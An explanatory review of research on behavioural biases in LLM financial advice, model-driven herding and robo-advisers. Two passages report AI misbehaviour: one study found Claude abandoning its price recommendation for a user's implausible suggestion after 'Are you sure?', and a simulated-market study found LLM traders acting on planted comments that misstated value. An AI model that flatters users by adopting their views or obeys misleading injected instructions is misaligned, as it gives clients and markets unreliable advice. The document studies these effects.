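In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 LLMs from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families 16 questions from psychology experiments. Each model answered each question 100 times. Six questions tested preferences, such as attitudes to losses, and ten tested beliefs, such as whether a model ignores sample size. Answers counted as rational if they followed expected utility theory or Bayes' rule, and as human-like if they matched the usual human mistake.

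One question involved two choices that people tend to make inconsistently, taking a sure gain but gambling to avoid an equivalent sure loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same choices in all 100 attempts, while Llama 3 70B chose the sure amount in both cases in all 100.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
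|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Smaller and older models had the opposite profile. Claude 2, for example, gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two belief questions correctly. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power make it better at statistics, but they did not test either idea. Recall could also produce both patterns, because the questions are decades old and textbooks give the right answers to the belief questions and report what most people chose in the preference questions.

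Asking a model the same question 100 times measures its consistency, but the comparison of preferences depends on only six questions. Human-like preferences are not always a fault, since disliking losses may be a matter of taste, but an adviser that changes its recommendation because of the wording is making a mistake either way.

### Forecasting a random series

Bini and colleagues also repeated an experiment on overextrapolation by Afrouzi and co-authors, in which people study a chart of past values and forecast the next ones. The values follow

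xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant, εₜ is a random shock and ρ is the persistence, meaning how much of one value carries over to the next. If ρ is 0, each value is independent of the last, and if ρ is 1, shocks never fade. The researchers set μ to 0 and the standard deviation of the shocks to 20. They generated 100 series for each of six values of ρ between 0 and 1. A model saw a chart of 40 values, made its forecasts, saw the next value and forecast again, for five rounds.

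The forecasts reveal the persistence that a model acts on, written ρ̂, through the regression

forecast of xₜ₊ₛ = c + ρ̂ˢ × xₜ + error

where s is the number of steps ahead. Suppose the true ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50. The best forecast is 20 for the next step and about 0.5 for five steps ahead. A forecaster who acts as if ρ were 0.7 would predict 35 and 8.4.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made one-step-ahead forecasts that implied a persistence close to the true persistence of the series. The smaller models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated persistence, especially when it was low, as people do. The three larger models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead, and these longer forecasts matter more to an investor saving for years.

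Giving the large models the formula and the values of μ and ρ made their one-step forecasts worse, although the best forecast then required only a multiplication and an addition. The models were probably not doing the arithmetic. In the original experiment, the same information made no difference to people's forecasts.

Size is also an imperfect guide to ability here. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but they list a higher score for GPT-4o on a general knowledge test, 88.7 against 86.5. The difference in forecasts may therefore come from something else, such as how each model reads charts.

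In another task, six models looked at price charts for 1,000 American shares and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. The larger models' decisions generally depended more on visually striking returns, which also sway human investors.

### Prompting a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 points for beliefs. Telling them to act as real-world retail investors lowered that share by 3.9 points for preferences and had no clear effect on beliefs.

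The models also labelled each answer as intuitive or calculated. On preference questions, the rational-investor prompt raised the share of answers labelled as calculated by 11.4 percentage points, and these answers were about 40 points more likely to be rational. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 points, roughly the whole effect of the prompt, which suggests that the prompt worked by making the models calculate more often.

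A four-step guide to working out expected utility did not reduce the biases, even though it asked for the calculation directly. This may be because the sample prompt asked for the choice before the explanation and limited the explanation to 50 words. An LLM writes its answer in order, so a calculation that comes after the choice cannot improve that choice.

Another prompt summarised prospect theory and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes. On three questions about prospect theory, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like ones rose by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to too much information, but the summary may also have led the models to reproduce the pattern it described. A firm cannot assume that warning a model about a bias will reduce it, although discouraging prompts did shrink price bubbles among Ouyang and Sui's LLM traders.

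### Tests on newer models

The 12 models came out between 2022 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Zheng (2025), in *Memory and Generative AI*, tested eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and its small versions, in an investment game. In each of six rounds, the model chooses between a bond that pays $3 and a share that pays either $10 or −$10. A good share has a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad share has a 25% chance. The model is not told which kind of share it has, but it sees the share's payoff after every choice.

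If the share is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, one payoff of $10 raises the probability that it is good to 75%. Its expected payoff is then $2.50, so the bond is still better on average. A second payoff of $10 raises the probability to 90% and the expected payoff to $4.

Before each choice, the model received a picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and a statement that it had nothing to do with the investment. Models were 17.7% more likely to choose the share after the most positive pictures than after the most negative ones, but their estimates of the probability that the share was good barely changed. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), a revision of the paper, reports an effect of 16.8 percentage points and stated probabilities close to Bayes' rule. As in the older models, beliefs were more rational than choices.

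The bias almost disappeared when Zheng switched to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, or told a model to reason step by step. This may be the most useful finding for anyone building an adviser, because the change is easy to make. It also fits the explanation that Bini and colleagues' prompts failed partly because the models had to choose first.

Training can also change how much risk a model takes. Zheng trained versions of GPT-4o mini on invented financial news, and they chose the share 65% of the time after training on good news and 49% after bad news. Training on invented restaurant reviews had a similar effect, with 49% after positive reviews and 36% after negative ones. A company that trains an adviser on its customer-service records could therefore unintentionally make the advice riskier or more cautious.

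Clients can also influence a model during the conversation. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) studied advice on what price to charge. When a user who had suggested a price asked "Are you sure?", Claude often dropped its recommendation and adopted the user's, even if the suggestion was implausible. ChatGPT changed its advice more cautiously. Investment advice may differ, but an overconfident investor who argues with such an adviser could end up receiving her own opinion as advice.

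Some faults in AI advice have little to do with the client. Studies reviewed in *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) found that LLMs' financial answers vary with the order of the options, favour particular products and differ between home and foreign markets. Correcting only the well-known human biases would miss these faults.

### Whose preferences the advice reflects

A model with no information about its client still relies on default assumptions. In *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2024) asked 1,272 Americans and GPT-4 to rate stocks, bonds and cash from 1 to 5. They generated 1,350 AI respondents, 150 with no description and 150 for each of eight groups defined by gender, age and income.

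For each of GPT-4's 150 undescribed respondents, the researchers found the human group with the most similar ratings. In 83% of cases this was young people with high incomes, who make up less than 30% of the population. If the human groups overlap heavily, small differences in ratings decide which group is closest, and the 83% figure exaggerates the contrast with the population. Almost all the respondents will also match the same group if GPT-4 gives nearly the same ratings every time.

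To test whether GPT-4 was adopting an identity or simply favouring stocks, Fedyk and colleagues showed it a few sample answers in which they had reversed the ratings of the groups. The model's default answers reversed too, and it began to prefer low-growth investments. This supports their view that GPT-4 answers as a young high earner unless instructed otherwise.

Describing the respondent's gender, age and income removed most of the problem. The model's average ratings for the eight groups then had a correlation of 0.73 with those of the corresponding people. The correlation is across 24 averages, one per group for each of stocks, bonds and cash, so part of it may reflect differences between the three assets that every group agrees on. But the model also reproduced the main differences between groups, such as men's higher ratings of stocks and older people's higher ratings of cash.

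Imitating investors accurately is useful for a survey but less clearly useful for advice. Women, older people and people with low incomes invest less in the stock market, and researchers regard this as a problem. An adviser that recommends holding more cash to a client because she is an older woman, regardless of her circumstances, would repeat this pattern.

The AI models' preferences were more consistent than people's. Someone who prefers stocks to bonds and bonds to cash should also prefer stocks to cash. The models' preferences met this condition in 98.7% of cases, compared with 84.4% for people. Most of the human violations came from people who were indifferent between at least two of the options, often because they knew little about them. An adviser could use inconsistent answers to identify clients who need the options explained before they choose a portfolio.

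A model can also have a full description of the client and make little use of most of it. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other traits varied almost independently. GPT-4o and three models from the GPT-5.4 family built each client a portfolio from 20 products. Ross and Lo then fitted simpler models to predict the portfolios from these traits and measured each trait's weight. In most models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight, and income carried very little.

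They summarised the weights with an index of concentration:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

where each s is one trait's share of the total weight. The index is 1 if a single trait decides everything. For GPT-4o's allocations to shares it was 0.78, about what a single trait with 88% of the weight would produce. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly.

Self-reported risk tolerance is a poor basis for advice, as the panic selling by self-declared experts suggests. An adviser that accepts a confident client's description of herself gives her more shares and does not correct her overconfidence. Human advisers may rely just as heavily on clients' self-reported tolerance, and Ross and Lo do not claim that each client has one correct portfolio.

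### Automated advice in real accounts

Robo-advisers, which choose or suggest portfolios automatically, predate LLMs, so researchers have been able to study how people use them to invest real money. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, examined a portfolio tool that a brokerage offered its clients. After adopting it, investors still showed the disposition effect, chased recent trends and favoured trading their best and worst performers, but all three biases were weaker.

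Other benefits depended on how many shares the investor held at the start. People with only a few became better diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. People with many gained little diversification and traded more, without earning higher returns on average. Adopters had larger accounts and traded more than other clients, so the results may not apply to people who would never sign up. Fedyk and colleagues cite later research in which the benefits of robo-advice differed with investors' age.

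A rule-based tool can reduce the disposition effect because it compares risks and expected returns, to which the client's purchase price is irrelevant. A chatbot that reads a client's whole message also learns that she is down 30% and hates the idea of selling, which could influence its advice. The field results are therefore good evidence that rule-based advice reduces the disposition effect, but only weak evidence that advice from an LLM does.

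### Training an adviser on investors' own trades

A client may ignore advice that does not suit her, so some developers train recommenders on what investors actually bought. Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations*, gave small LLMs each customer's past trades and a summary of past prices. The model then recommended assets for the next 180 days. They trained it with a method called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each recommendation. (The method takes its name from prospect theory, and does not by itself teach the model a client's biases.)

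| | Asset made a profit | Asset did not |
|---|---|---|
| Customer bought it | Desirable | Undesirable |
| Customer did not buy it | Undesirable | Undesirable |

The resulting system was better than the competing recommenders at picking assets that were both profitable and later bought by customers. Some competitors, such as one based on decision trees, picked profitable assets more often but matched customers' purchases less well.

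The labels give the system no credit for recommending a purchase that lost money, but they don't correct for good purchases a customer never made. If a customer has all her money in three technology companies and never buys a bond fund, recommending a profitable bond fund counts as undesirable, so training pushes the model away from the advice she most needs. The labels can also reward luck, because in a strongly rising market most purchases make a profit over 180 days, including those made by chasing a trend.

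Bad selling decisions are harder to detect because the labels concern purchases. The system would not flag a customer who mistakenly keeps losing shares for years. Matching past purchases is also a weak test of advice, because a system with a perfect score would recommend only what customers were going to buy anyway. A better test would offer the recommendations to randomly chosen customers and compare their later returns and risks with those of the rest.

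Spadea and Seneviratne reasonably reply by citing research on the same dataset, in which investors were more likely to adopt recommendations that fitted their behaviour, even when the expected returns were lower. A modest improvement that investors accept can help them more than an ideal portfolio that they reject. However, an adviser should respect investors' preferences but not their mistakes, and the two are hard to separate because a record of purchases does not show which is which.

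### Shared advice and herding

The remaining worry is that AI advisers could lead many investors to make the same errors. In the noise-trader model of De Long and colleagues, errors move prices only if many traders share them. Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, published by the CFA Institute in November, argues that private investors who rely on the same AI tools will be wrong together, and that professionals could profit from the mispricing. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, also for the CFA Institute, argues that trading by LLMs creates new risks for the whole financial system. These are expected effects, and whether they occur depends on how many people use these tools, whether the tools agree, and whether their users trade alike.

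Estimates of how many investors use AI vary widely. In SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026), 75% of investors used AI for decisions. In a Fidelity International survey reported in International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*, 23% of private investors in the UK did, with 36% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5% among those over 55. The surveys covered different people and probably asked different questions, so the gap does not measure how the two countries differ.

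Both surveys count people who use AI to help them decide, which is not the same as delegating the decision. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans handing their portfolios to AI agents, but there seems to be no reliable count of how many do.

Evidence on whether models agree is mixed. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed shares from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same share, 97.0% of the results were unanimous Buys in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, and Zhang converts this into an effective number of independent advisers:

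effective number = 3 / (1 + 2 × correlation) = 3 / 2.92 = 1.03

If three independent advisers were each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 65% of the time. The three models' majority was right 59.9% of the time, so asking all three added almost nothing.

The sample exaggerates the agreement because it leaves out Holds. A model can rate a doubtful share Hold and so drop out of the comparison. Of all DeepSeek's calls, 27.5% were Sells, so most of its Sells must have come when at least one other model made no call. The high error correlation also follows almost automatically from the unanimous Buys, since models that give the same answer are right or wrong together. Zhang chose the shares, mostly in technology companies, and 830 of Zhang's own 833 calls were Buys, so the optimism was not limited to the models.

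Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, found that six leading models disagreed substantially when predicting share returns from news headlines, and attributed this to systematic differences in how the models reason about causes. Models may therefore share a general optimism about large companies and still interpret the same news differently.

Variety among models also helps only if the models that trade are varied. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) distinguishes the models that firms have installed from those that act on a given event. In its example of news about layoffs, 40% of active decisions moved from model families that sold on balance to a family that only bought. That shift accounted for 108 of the 109 orders by which net orders changed.

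Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, calculated how much variety can achieve. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and value. If the remainders have a variance of σ² and an average correlation of r, the variance of the average across N models is

variance = (1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²

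Adding models shrinks only the first term. In the study's data, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so averaging eight models would cut the variance to about 0.011, and averaging a thousand would barely reduce it further. More capable models were more closely correlated, even across companies. But the 21 pairs in this test came from only seven models, so they provide less independent evidence than the p-value of 0.001 suggests.

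Correlation helped or harmed the researchers' simulated markets depending on whether the information was accurate. With an accurate signal of value, more LLM traders brought prices closer to value. The researchers then gave every trader comments claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of LLMs, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also told traders to act on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tested whether models follow bad instructions.

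*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines trading in 2,340 shares during 21 full ChatGPT outages in American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, which suggests that some of them rely on ChatGPT when they trade. Shares also moved together less, with the strongest common pattern within an industry explaining 14.1% of the variation in returns during outages, against 20.8% at other times.

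The paper concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike and causes herding, but its most direct measure of herding does not support this. If ChatGPT led people to trade in the same direction, orders should have become less one-sided during outages. The estimated change was towards more one-sided orders, and it was not statistically significant. The paper's finding that opinions diverged more during outages is inferred from unusually heavy trading, not from what investors believed. The evidence that ChatGPT encourages overreaction is also weak. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by private investors preceded a brief fall in price and then a recovery, but the difference from outages was mostly significant only at the 10% level, and there was no similar pattern for buying.

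Outages have also produced evidence of benefits. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices took longer to absorb information while ChatGPT was down. In the paper's model, AI makes investors' orders better informed but also correlates their errors, so as more people adopt it, prices at first become more accurate and later less so. Nobody has established the level of adoption at which accuracy starts to fall. Testing whether users of the same model make the same trades would require account records linked to their questions, and He's study acknowledges that it has neither.
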